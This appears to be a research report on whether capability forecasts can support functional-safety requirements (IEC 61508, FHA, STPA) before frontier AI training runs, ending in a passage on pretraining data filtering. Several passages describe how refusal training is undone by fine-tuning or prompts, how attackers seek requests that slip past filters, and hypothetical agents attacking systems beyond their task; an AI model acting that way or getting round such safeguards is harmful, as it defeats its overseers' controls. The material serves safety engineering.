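# Hazard analysis before frontier training runs: can capability forecasts support safety requirements written in advance?

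## What does functional safety require before design begins, and why is a frontier model a hard case?

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps risk from malfunctioning control systems at a tolerable level. It applies to chemical plants, railway signalling, cars, medical devices and other systems in which a sensor, a piece of logic and a valve or brake must act in time to prevent an injury. Its main reference is IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Several industries have derived their own standards from it. Under the standard, engineers look for hazards (potential sources of harm) and write safety requirements (checkable statements of what a system or its safeguards must do) before they design the safeguards.

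Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, train a model first and only afterward find out much of what it can do. To write safety requirements in advance, they would need a capability forecast, a prediction of the model's abilities made before the model exists. How good that forecast must be depends on what it would be used for in the engineering method.

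### From concept to requirements

Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Functional Safety* (2026), describe the 16 phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle, from first concept to decommissioning. Phases 1 to 5 produce the requirements, and the safety systems are specified and built only in phases 9 and 10.

In the concept and scope phases, engineers choose the "equipment under control", which is the machine, plant or vehicle that contains the hazard, and draw a boundary around it. Lundteigen warns against drawing it too tightly, because analysing a ship's propeller apart from its engine, for example, would miss hazards that arise between the two. Engineers leave safety systems outside the boundary because they don't yet know which ones the equipment will need.

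Hazard and risk analysis is phase 3. A common technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists go through a plant's piping and instrumentation drawings section by section. They combine a process parameter (flow, pressure, temperature, level) with a guideword (no, more, less, reverse) and ask what would follow. For example, "more pressure" in a vessel that separates gas from liquid could result from an outlet valve closing without a command, and could lead to an explosion. They then estimate how often the cause arises and how bad the consequence would be.

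Phase 4 turns these findings into overall safety requirements. Each requirement specifies what a safety function must do, which the hazard analysis determines, and how well it must do it, which the risk assessment determines (IEC, 2022). Phase 5, allocation, divides the required risk reduction among several safeguards. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would reach excess pressure once a year, but the owner tolerates this only once in 1,000 years. An electronic shutdown reduces the frequency by a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve reduces it by the remaining factor of 10, provided that a fault in one cannot disable the other.

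Here, "before design" means before the protective system is designed. The plant itself already exists on paper, and the people in the workshop have the drawings. The method works because a competent engineer can identify hazards from those drawings. For example, if a drawing shows a closed vessel with an inflow and a valve that can jam, the engineer can deduce that pressure in the vessel could rise too high.

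ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows the same order under other names. A team begins with an item definition, which describes what an item such as electric power steering does, how it connects to the rest of the car, and the conditions in which it operates. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, the team pairs each malfunction with driving situations, such as unintended steering torque at motorway speed. It rates each pair, called a hazardous event, for the severity of the injuries, how often drivers are in that situation, and how well a driver could keep control. The ratings yield an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. For each hazardous event with a level, the team writes a safety goal, for instance that the system shall not apply unintended steering torque. The goal doesn't specify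 how to achieve this. Engineers choose hardware and software later, and must trace those choices back to the goal. Aerospace engineers also start from a list of functions, in a method called functional hazard assessment.

### A worked example

Suppose that pressure in a tank rises to a dangerous level 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that one automatic shutdown function stands between that event and an explosion. The tolerable accident rate is 0.0002 a year, once in 5,000 years. If the shutdown fails on a fraction *p* of the occasions that call for it, accidents happen 0.1 × *p* times a year. The largest acceptable value is therefore

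*p* = 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002,

or one failure in 500 demands. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL is a discrete grade of how dependably a safety function must work when the situation calls for it. For functions that act less than once a year on average, the bands are these:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
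|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The shutdown function needs SIL 2. That grade determines how much redundancy the hardware must have and how strictly the team must develop and test the software. The grade applies to the function, so a manufacturer cannot make a tank safe by adding a device labeled SIL 2 if the device does the wrong thing.

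Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, makes this point with a short equation:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions.

The maximum risk reduction is what the safety functions would achieve if they never failed. Some risk would still remain, because a valve that closes as designed may close too slowly for some accidents. Wrong actions, such as a shutdown when stopping is dangerous, add new risk. Fowler concludes that engineers cannot set a tolerable failure rate for a safeguard until they know how much risk the equipment poses without any safeguard and how much of that risk the safeguard could remove if it never failed.

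In the tank example, that knowledge is the figure of 0.1 a year. Process engineers take such figures from operating experience, company standard values and handbooks of component failure rates. Fowler concedes that the unprotected risk can be hard to estimate, especially in transport, and the standard allows other ways to set a target. All of these methods depend on someone having already identified the hazardous events.

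### Why the order matters

Early analysis lets a team remove a hazard while doing so is still cheap. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, treats functional safety as only one way of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to eliminating them and to inherently safe design. If a team sees from the drawings that a chemical plant would produce an explosive mixture, it can choose another process. Once the plant is built, changing the process means cutting pipe, halting production and repeating the validation, so owners tend to add a safeguard and leave the hazard in place.

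Writing requirements early also keeps them independent of the product. If the team in the tank example built the shutdown function first, measured that it fails on 3% of demands, and then wrote a requirement of "no more than 5%", the function would pass. But accidents would occur 0.003 times a year, fifteen times the tolerable rate, and the test would not reveal the problem because the team had fitted the requirement to the result. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether every requirement written late has this defect.

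*Out of control* (2003), a study by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small and dates from 1995, although HSE considered the lessons still valid in 2003. It also contains only failures, so it cannot show how many systems with equally poor specifications ran for decades without trouble, but it is still a reason to put effort into specification.

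The 20% share for later changes explains why engineers must reopen the hazard analysis when the system changes, even after design has begun. Lundteigen notes that even a new setpoint, or a replacement sensor with a different measuring range, can send a team back to the hazard assessment. Practitioners therefore write requirements early but expect to revise them as they learn more, and they check the hazards again with each revision.

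### How a frontier model comes about

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer chooses an architecture, the number of adjustable parameters, the text and other data, and the amount of computation. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

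Post-training shapes and extends the result. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out the model's full capabilities through careful prompts, further fine-tuning or tools such as a web browser. In deployment, the developer offers the model to users or publishes its parameters, and outsiders begin their own elicitation.

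Before training, then, the developer has specified the data, the model's size and a training objective. None of these is what engineers call an intended function, which states what the system is to do, for whom and under which conditions. They also can't be used like a plant drawing, because a reader who knows the parameter count and the languages in the data still can't deduce whether the model will find flaws in software or help a novice through a laboratory protocol. The developer learns this from tests on the trained model, and some of it only from users.

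Lundteigen describes a version of this problem in a much narrower setting. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety systems, and one reason she gives is that training data specify such a system only implicitly. Reviewers cannot check its code as they would conventional software, and it may behave unexpectedly where the data were incomplete. She has in mind a component that must perform one safety function, whereas a frontier model has no single function to check against.

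Risk planning in general faces the same difficulty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compared current practice with established risk standards stage by stage. Those standards start from the intended use, but planners for a frontier model must also cover foreseeable misuse. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because the model's capabilities vary with its prompts, tools and surrounding software. The line between producer and user is also unclear, because other firms fine-tune and reuse models across sectors. Ziosi and colleagues also question when a developer knows enough to set objectives, since these depend on risks it has yet to identify. They list these as open problems and propose no solutions.

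One result is that frontier models have no ready counterpart to the tank calculation. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight to one per billion flight-hours. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards. A threshold marks a point where serious harm becomes possible. It doesn't include how many people would attempt the harm or how often they would succeed, which is roughly the information in the figure of 0.1 a year.

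Frontier models differ from ordinary engineered systems in degree, however. Industrial plants also surprise their designers, and a developer planning a new model can usually test an older one and measure smaller ones. But the developer has no engineering drawing from which to derive the new model's abilities.

### Capability, propensity and use

A safety requirement for a model can concern its capability, propensity or use. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. Propensity is what the model tends to do when nobody steers it toward harm. Use is what people ask it to do, and with what access and tools.

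One hazard is that a model breaks into computer networks. A capability requirement for this hazard might be that the model completes no full attack on a defended test network, even with the best available elicitation. A propensity requirement might be that an agent doing ordinary programming work attacks systems outside its task in fewer than one in 100,000 runs. A use requirement might be that the deployed service blocks a stated share of requests for attack code and limits the remaining access to vetted security firms.

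A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. One that never attacks unprompted may still competently carry out an attack for a customer who asks, and filters on customers' requests do not stop an agent that misbehaves inside the developer's own network. The requirements also have to be met at different times. Pretraining largely determines the model's raw ability, post-training strongly influences its propensities, and controls on use are not needed until somebody has access. But how strong those controls must be depends on capability. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests may be enough for a weak model but not for one that could cause a catastrophe if a single request got through. A wrong capability forecast therefore makes the other two kinds of requirement unreliable as well.

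### Standards on AI in functional safety

Standards bodies are now writing rules for AI in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for Part 1, specifies that engineers are to apply that part together with existing functional safety standards. The series is unfinished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

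IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. The voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sorts AI software into three classes. It covers Class I, which existing methods can handle, and allows Class II only with the added requirements of TS 22440. For Class III, where no known set of methods suffices, a note applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. The final wording may differ. IEC's 2026 entry under the same title lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. All of this work assumes that an engineer can say which function the AI performs, or which equipment it controls, before the analysis starts.

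## Can hazards be analysed when a model has no defined intended function?

Functional hazard assessment (FHA) lets aircraft engineers identify hazards before they design the equipment. They list what the aircraft must do, such as hold cabin pressure or stop on the runway, and ask how each function could go wrong and what would follow. A general-purpose model has no such list of functions. Engineers and researchers have proposed several substitutes, but most recover only part of the analysis.

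### FHA on an aircraft's brakes

The main reference for civil aircraft is SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, which manufacturers follow to show that a design meets certification rules. Functional hazard assessment (FHA) comes early in that process. According to *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*, a NASA paper, experts carry it out for the whole aircraft and again for each system, recording functions, phases of operation, failure conditions, effects and mitigations in a table. The severity classes and probability targets below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules.

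SAE International's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* uses braking as its worked example. A simplified version starts with one function, "slow the aircraft on the ground". The team lists the ways it can fail: the brakes may not work at all, may work only partly, or may come on without a command. It splits each of these by whether the crew receives a warning. Then it traces the effects through each phase of flight and classifies them on a five-step scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The severities in this table are typical, and a real team would have to justify them for its own aircraft.

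| Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Severity | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All braking lost, no warning | Landing | The crew finds out on the runway and overruns it at speed | Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion |
| All braking lost, crew warned | Landing | The crew diverts to a longer runway and prepares the cabin | Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million |
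| All braking lost, crew warned | Taxi | The crew stops by other means and calls a tug | Minor | No calculation required |
| All wheels brake without a command | Late in the take-off run | The aircraft can neither take off nor stop in time | Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion |

The first two rows differ only in the warning, which here relaxes the target by a factor of 100. The team also looks at combinations of failures, because two that are minor on their own may be catastrophic together.

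Requirements follow from the rows. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* quotes one for the last row: once the aircraft has passed the speed at which the pilot must continue the take-off, uncommanded braking of all wheels must occur fewer than 5 times in a billion flights. For a five-hour flight, that is one in a billion per flight-hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The severity class also determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function.

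The FAA points out that failure conditions at the level of the whole aircraft don't depend on how designers implement the functions, so a team can fill in the functional hazard assessment (FHA) table before anyone has chosen between hydraulic and electric brakes. This makes FHA attractive for AI, where developers can't infer a model's abilities from its architecture, but FHA does need a list of functions.

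### Where the steps fail for a general-purpose model

A manufacturer can list all of an aircraft's functions because it decides what the aircraft is for, whereas the user of a language model decides what the model is for with each prompt. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements. Khlaaf (2023) observes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

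The next step, stating failure conditions, assumes that harm comes from a malfunction or a failure to work as intended. If a model writes working malicious code for a criminal, nothing has failed. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Thomas (2018) describes the accident of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in September 1993. To confirm that the aircraft was on the ground, the software held back the braking systems until it detected a load of 6.3 tons on the wheels. The wheel brakes were delayed by 4 seconds and the thrust reversers by 9, and by then the aircraft had used 1,525 of the runway's 2,800 metres. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as its designers specified, and Airbus afterward lowered the threshold to 2 tons. Deliberate misuse is even further outside the method, because SAE International excludes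 security threats from ARP4761A.

Tracing effects by flight phase has no obvious counterpart for a model either. The same answer may go to a student, a hospital or a program with access to a bank account. A warning helps only if somebody has the training and time to act on it, as a flight crew does, and many users can't tell that an answer is wrong. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways others could misuse their systems, so they leave the conditions of use largely unexamined.

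Probability targets raise a different problem, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate as hardware does. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the triggering condition arises, until someone changes the design. Aviation therefore requires more rigorous development for software whose failure would be more severe. This approach relies on engineers being able to infer a system's behaviour from its design, and Khlaaf objects that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A developer can still measure how often a finished model complies with a set of harmful requests, but that rate holds only for that set, and an attacker will try others.

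Severity assessment is the part of FHA that still works best when a model has no defined intended function. Public health experts can say how bad the release of a dangerous pathogen would be without knowing anything about the model that contributed to it.

### Capabilities in place of functions

When a model has no defined intended function, the team can list its capabilities and treat them as functions, which is the substitute closest to current practice. For each capability, the team asks who could use it, for what, and with what result. Loss and malfunction are no longer the main concern, so the guidewords have to change. The team instead asks what would happen if the model performed the task as well as a novice, a specialist, or a team of specialists at low cost.

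For example, a model that found exploitable software flaws only as well as a novice would add little to the scanning tools that anyone can already download. If it could match a specialist at low cost, many more people could break into networks, although many more owners could also repair theirs. A team can write both entries before training starts because each describes what would follow if the model had that level of ability. Like the aircraft-level failure conditions, the entries don't depend on how the model works inside. Developers' capability thresholds are informal entries of this kind.

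The list is weak because of how experts compile it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reviewed how frontier developers' published safety frameworks describe the search for hazards, and found expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. A list drawn up this way contains the abilities experts already worry about. They have no test for its completeness, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can check its list of functions against the specification. Some harms, such as the risks to fundamental rights that Ziosi and colleagues cite, don't appear in a model's performance at all. Conditional entries also require a capability forecast to estimate whether their conditions will come true.

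### Analysing named uses

A developer can also analyse the uses it has in mind. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, did this at OpenAI for Codex, an early code-writing model that customers used through an API. They measured its abilities before assessing its risks. They concede that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but explain that an ordinary risk assessment implicitly relies on knowing what a system can do and how it fails, which nobody yet knew for language models.

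The measurements showed that Codex could handle relations among two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It also wrote poor code for programs that do several things at once, and struggled to lay out programs across several modules.

Khlaaf and colleagues then rated each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They wrote new severity definitions because the standard ones did not cover harms such as discrimination or manipulation. They often could not estimate numerical probabilities, so they chose the letters by judgment, using the capability results. Each pair of ratings determines a decision, so a hazard rated 2B, for example, is unacceptable and requires an immediate stop. They gave that rating to Codex's tendency to continue a user's buggy code with more bugs. They expected safeguards such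 as automatic code checks to lower the rating to 2C, at which senior managers decide whether to accept the hazard.

Another of their hazards shows how much such a table depends on the model's capability. In it, someone gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, and the model makes the system easier to build. The severity is 1, and the probability is E only because Codex could not yet write code beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. A rating of 1E is acceptable with management review, 1D needs a decision by senior managers, and 1C means stopping operations. A successor that raised the probability to C would therefore make this hazard unacceptable, even with the same users and purpose. Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as the model advanced, and specified continuous evaluation as the check. Coding models have since gone well past the limits measured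 in Codex, so the original reason for the E no longer holds.

Khlaaf herself criticised the framework a year later, in her 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. She wrote that it did not explain how to carry out the assessment across many applications, and that its sources of hazards were too general to help an analyst identify specific hazards. She proposes using the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving that describes the conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm can arise, the protected groups it may affect and the organisation's own assets. Khlaaf would also require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Trail of Bits (2023) likewise argued,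 in a response to a US government consultation, that AI accountability is impossible without a defined context.

Within such a domain, FHA becomes possible again. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records for its doctors. The function is clear, and one clear failure condition is a summary that leaves out a drug allergy with no sign that anything is missing. The team can work out the effect of this failure, allow for the doctor's own check, and set a tolerable rate for it.

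However, a domain limits harm only if something enforces it. A car can be built to drive itself only on the motorway, but a general-purpose model with unrestricted access has no such boundary, and someone who steals it will not respect the developer's list of uses. Khlaaf answers that engineers have never had to assess a product for every conceivable task, and that presuming they must do so first would be unproductive and contrary to safety practice. This is a strong argument about deployment, where a developer can decline to offer a use that it hasn't assessed. It is weaker for the decision to train, because the model will have the abilities whichever uses the developer later permits.

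### Analysing the safeguards

The safeguards around a model have intended functions. A filter should block harmful requests, a storage system should prevent copying of the model's parameters, and a shutdown procedure should halt a run. Each can go through an FHA in the ordinary way. For example, an FHA of the filter would consider whether it could let a harmful request through, block a legitimate one, or stop working with or without alerting the operators.

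In aviation, the FAA requires the reliability of a system that protects against an outside event, such as a fire in the cargo hold, to take account of both the chance that the protection fails and the chance that the event occurs. An example with invented numbers applies this rule to a filter. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a serious attack, and one in 1,000 would succeed with the answer. Without a filter, one attack a year would succeed. If society tolerates one successful attack every 100 years, the filter may miss 1 request in 100. If a more capable model lets one in ten of these people succeed, 100 attacks a year would succeed without a filter, and the filter may miss only 1 request in 10,000.

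The team can name the filter's failure conditions before training, but it can't set the permitted miss rate until it has a forecast. The calculation also treats misses as random, but attackers look for requests that get through, and the most competent attackers are probably the best at finding them.

Regulators have sometimes set fixed rules instead of relying on failure frequencies. The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from probability analysis because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine how often they occur or how they end. Instead, it requires that such a failure at most double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The FAA also prescribes design features or specific reliability tests for some evacuation equipment, because it could not define suitable scenarios. An AI developer could write rules of this type before training, without a forecast. For instance,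 it could require that no single employee can copy the parameters and that no single fault can disable both the filter and its alarm. But the brake rule limits a physical quantity, while nobody can yet say how much harm a given rule about filters or storage would still allow.

### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and her colleagues developed, begins with the losses a team wants to prevent rather than with functions or failures. AVIATE (2024) places FHA among the older techniques based on the assumption that a chain of failure events leads to each accident. The losses in STPA can include deaths, environmental damage or the theft of protected information. STPA covers intentional losses as well as accidental ones, so security is part of the analysis from the start.

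STPA has four stages. The team first defines the losses and the hazardous states of the system that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Third, it asks of each command whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, it works out scenarios that would explain each unsafe command.

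In the braking example, the command "brake" is unsafe if it is missing on landing, comes four seconds late on a wet runway, occurs during take-off, or stops before the aircraft has slowed down. The Warsaw accident fits this scheme even though no component failed, because the software represented the situation incorrectly. MIT researchers applied STPA to the wheel brake system that SAE uses in the earlier edition of its guidance. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a mailing-list post, quotes their conclusion that STPA identified hazards the SAE process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. MIT is Leveson's university, so the comparison isn't independent.

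For frontier AI, the controllers include people and committees as well as software. For example, a manager's approval to release a model is a command. It is unsafe if the tests behind it underestimated the model's capabilities, and one possible scenario is that a deadline cut the testing short. A developer can draw this part of the diagram before training because it knows its own organisation.

Mylius tried STPA on one published threat scenario for a frontier developer. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the existing safety argument had not made explicit, including pressure from conflicting business goals. That argument was a sketch not meant to be exhaustive, so the result shows that STPA can add causes but not how it would compare with a thorough analysis by other means. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. He also answers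 the objection that the method is too laborious by citing a Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA produces constraints rather than probabilities, so it can't determine how reliable a safeguard must be. Mylius regards expert judgment as perhaps the most suitable basis for deciding this where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. He also lists model evaluation results and the developer's capability thresholds among the inputs to the analysis, though no evaluations of the new model exist before training. A team can still write the constraint that the model must not send confidential data to outsiders, but it needs a capability forecast to decide whether the safeguards enforcing it must stop a model with little hacking skill or one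 as skilled as an expert hacker.

### Probabilities in coarse bands

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to damage and combine the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the method doesn't carry over directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may fail in ways no analyst has anticipated. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

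Their version replaces components with "aspects" of the system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running programs). Assessors go through the aspects systematically, tracing paths from each one to harm in society, and work backward from harms to the aspects that could cause them. They place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. To assess the risk that a system gains access to sensitive information, for example, they would use theoretical analysis to list possible routes of attack, then run tests to find which ones work. A spreadsheet tool combines the estimates into a report card.

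This adds the estimate of likelihood that capability thresholds leave out, and other experts can challenge assumptions that are written down. But a broad likelihood band leads to a broad range of possible requirements. For example, the pressure tank is allowed to explode at most 0.0002 times a year. If assessors can say only that the dangerous event occurs between once a year and once in 100 years, the safeguard may fail on at most one demand in 5,000 at one end of the range and one in 50 at the other. Under IEC 61508, these limits correspond to safety integrity levels 3 and 1. The team can design for the stricter limit, but this costs more.

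The bands are likely to be even wider before pretraining. Wisakanto and colleagues use evidence from tests of the system, inspection of its internals and experience with comparable systems. Only the last is available for a planned model, so its bands depend on how much analysts trust the comparison.

### A part built for an unknown vehicle

Car makers' suppliers have long developed products without knowing their final use. A chipmaker may sell the same microcontroller for steering, brakes and airbags, and designs it before any of these systems exists. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it assumes a car maker will have and what it assumes about the surrounding system, for instance that a separate circuit will detect if the processor freezes. It develops and tests the chip against these assumptions.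 The car maker later does its own hazard analysis and checks whether the assumptions hold for its vehicle. Where they don't, someone has to change the chip or the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

A model developer could likewise assume that no customer will let the model make payments without a person's approval, and tell every customer to confirm this before connecting the model to a payment system. The assumption is specific enough to check, and the developer can write it before training. Each party also does the work it is equipped for, since a bank knows its payment system far better than the developer does.

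The comparison with a chipmaker weakens in two ways. A chipmaker specifies what its chip does, whereas a model may turn out to have capabilities that nobody specified. The procedure also requires an integrator, a known company that is responsible for the finished product. Someone who misuses a chat service, or downloads a model's parameters and runs them at home, will not confirm the developer's assumptions. For hazards on the developer's own premises, the developer is both supplier and integrator and has to do the whole analysis itself.

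### An illustrative table for a planned model

Khlaaf and colleagues published a hazard analysis of Codex, a language model, which they describe as similar to a system hazard analysis rather than an FHA. It is uncertain whether any developer has published an FHA of a frontier model. Mylius found in 2025 that frontier developers did not describe any structured approach to hazard analysis in detail.

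The following illustrative table does not describe any real model. It combines the substitutes, with a named use in the first row, safeguards in the next three and a capability in the fifth.

| Function or ability | Failure condition or harmful outcome | What the team can fill in before training | What needs a capability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise patient records for doctors | The summary omits a drug allergy, without warning | Effect, severity and tolerable error rate | Nothing for the requirement; tests show later whether the model meets it |
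| Halt the training run on command | The run continues and no alarm sounds | Time limit for stopping; rule that no single fault may prevent it | Nothing for these two requirements |
| Keep the parameters from being copied | An outsider copies them unnoticed | Failure condition; rule that no employee can copy them alone | Severity, and so how skilled an attacker the storage must withstand |
| Block harmful requests | The filter lets one through and no alarm sounds | Failure condition; requirement for an alarm | Highest acceptable miss rate |
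| Find and exploit flaws in defended networks | An attacker succeeds because the model performs well | Severity, if the model has the ability | Whether it will have the ability, and how reliably and cheaply |
| An ability that nobody has listed | Unknown | Nothing | A forecast of the listed abilities doesn't help |

The third and fourth rows depend on the forecast in the fifth. If that forecast is too low, the storage and the filter will be too weak but may still pass every test against their written requirements. In an aircraft FHA, by contrast, the severity of a brake failure follows from the aircraft's weight, speed and runway length, which the team can look up or calculate.

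## Which requirements must be fixed before pretraining, and how accurate must the forecast be?

A developer needs a capability forecast only for safeguards that it can't add after testing the finished model. If a filter on users' requests proves too weak in tests, engineers can strengthen it before release, but if the model has learned dangerous biology from its pretraining data, they may have to train it again from the start. The forecast matters most for the safeguards that must be in place earliest.

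### Sorting the measures by deadline

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) places some decisions before a training run and others before deployment. Before the run, a developer tests weaker models and tries to forecast how the planned model will perform. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can change the data or architecture, train a smaller model, or delay the run. It chooses the guardrails for users later, when it can test the model itself. The following table extends this division to particular measures.

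| Measure | Latest moment to put it in place | If the developer is late |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the pretraining data | Before pretraining | It must retrain, or suppress the knowledge afterward by methods that are easier to undo |
| Confine risky knowledge to parameters that can be deleted | Before pretraining | The same |
| Protect the parameters from theft | Before a version worth stealing exists | A thief keeps the copy |
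| Isolate the training and test environments | Before a capable model runs programs in them | The model may damage outside systems |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Before release | The release has to wait |
| Filter requests, vet users and limit access | Before outsiders can use the model | The release has to wait |

Safety measures that can be added after pretraining may be weaker than those that must be in place before it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that once a base model (the product of pretraining alone) has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and users can extract it with clever prompts or further fine-tuning. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the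 "weights"). Anyone who downloads such a model can train the refusals away and run it without a request filter, so its developer depends much more on measures taken before pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if developers remove the relevant text before training. The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reviewed the rest. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

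They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about weapons. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored at about chance, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

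The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

The filtered models could still use information that someone gave them, and they did well on the test when a prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model with a search tool might therefore find what the filter had removed, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use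 the same tool directly.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and that these appear in a small share of documents, whereas it needs no special knowledge to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking is probably hard to filter out, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which customers want the model to learn.

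The experiment was also far from the frontier. The models were small, handled only text, and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

### Whether filtering holds up in larger models

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared how well each predicted medical text. At the largest size, a token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but expecting the trend to continue is itself a forecast. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI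 Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

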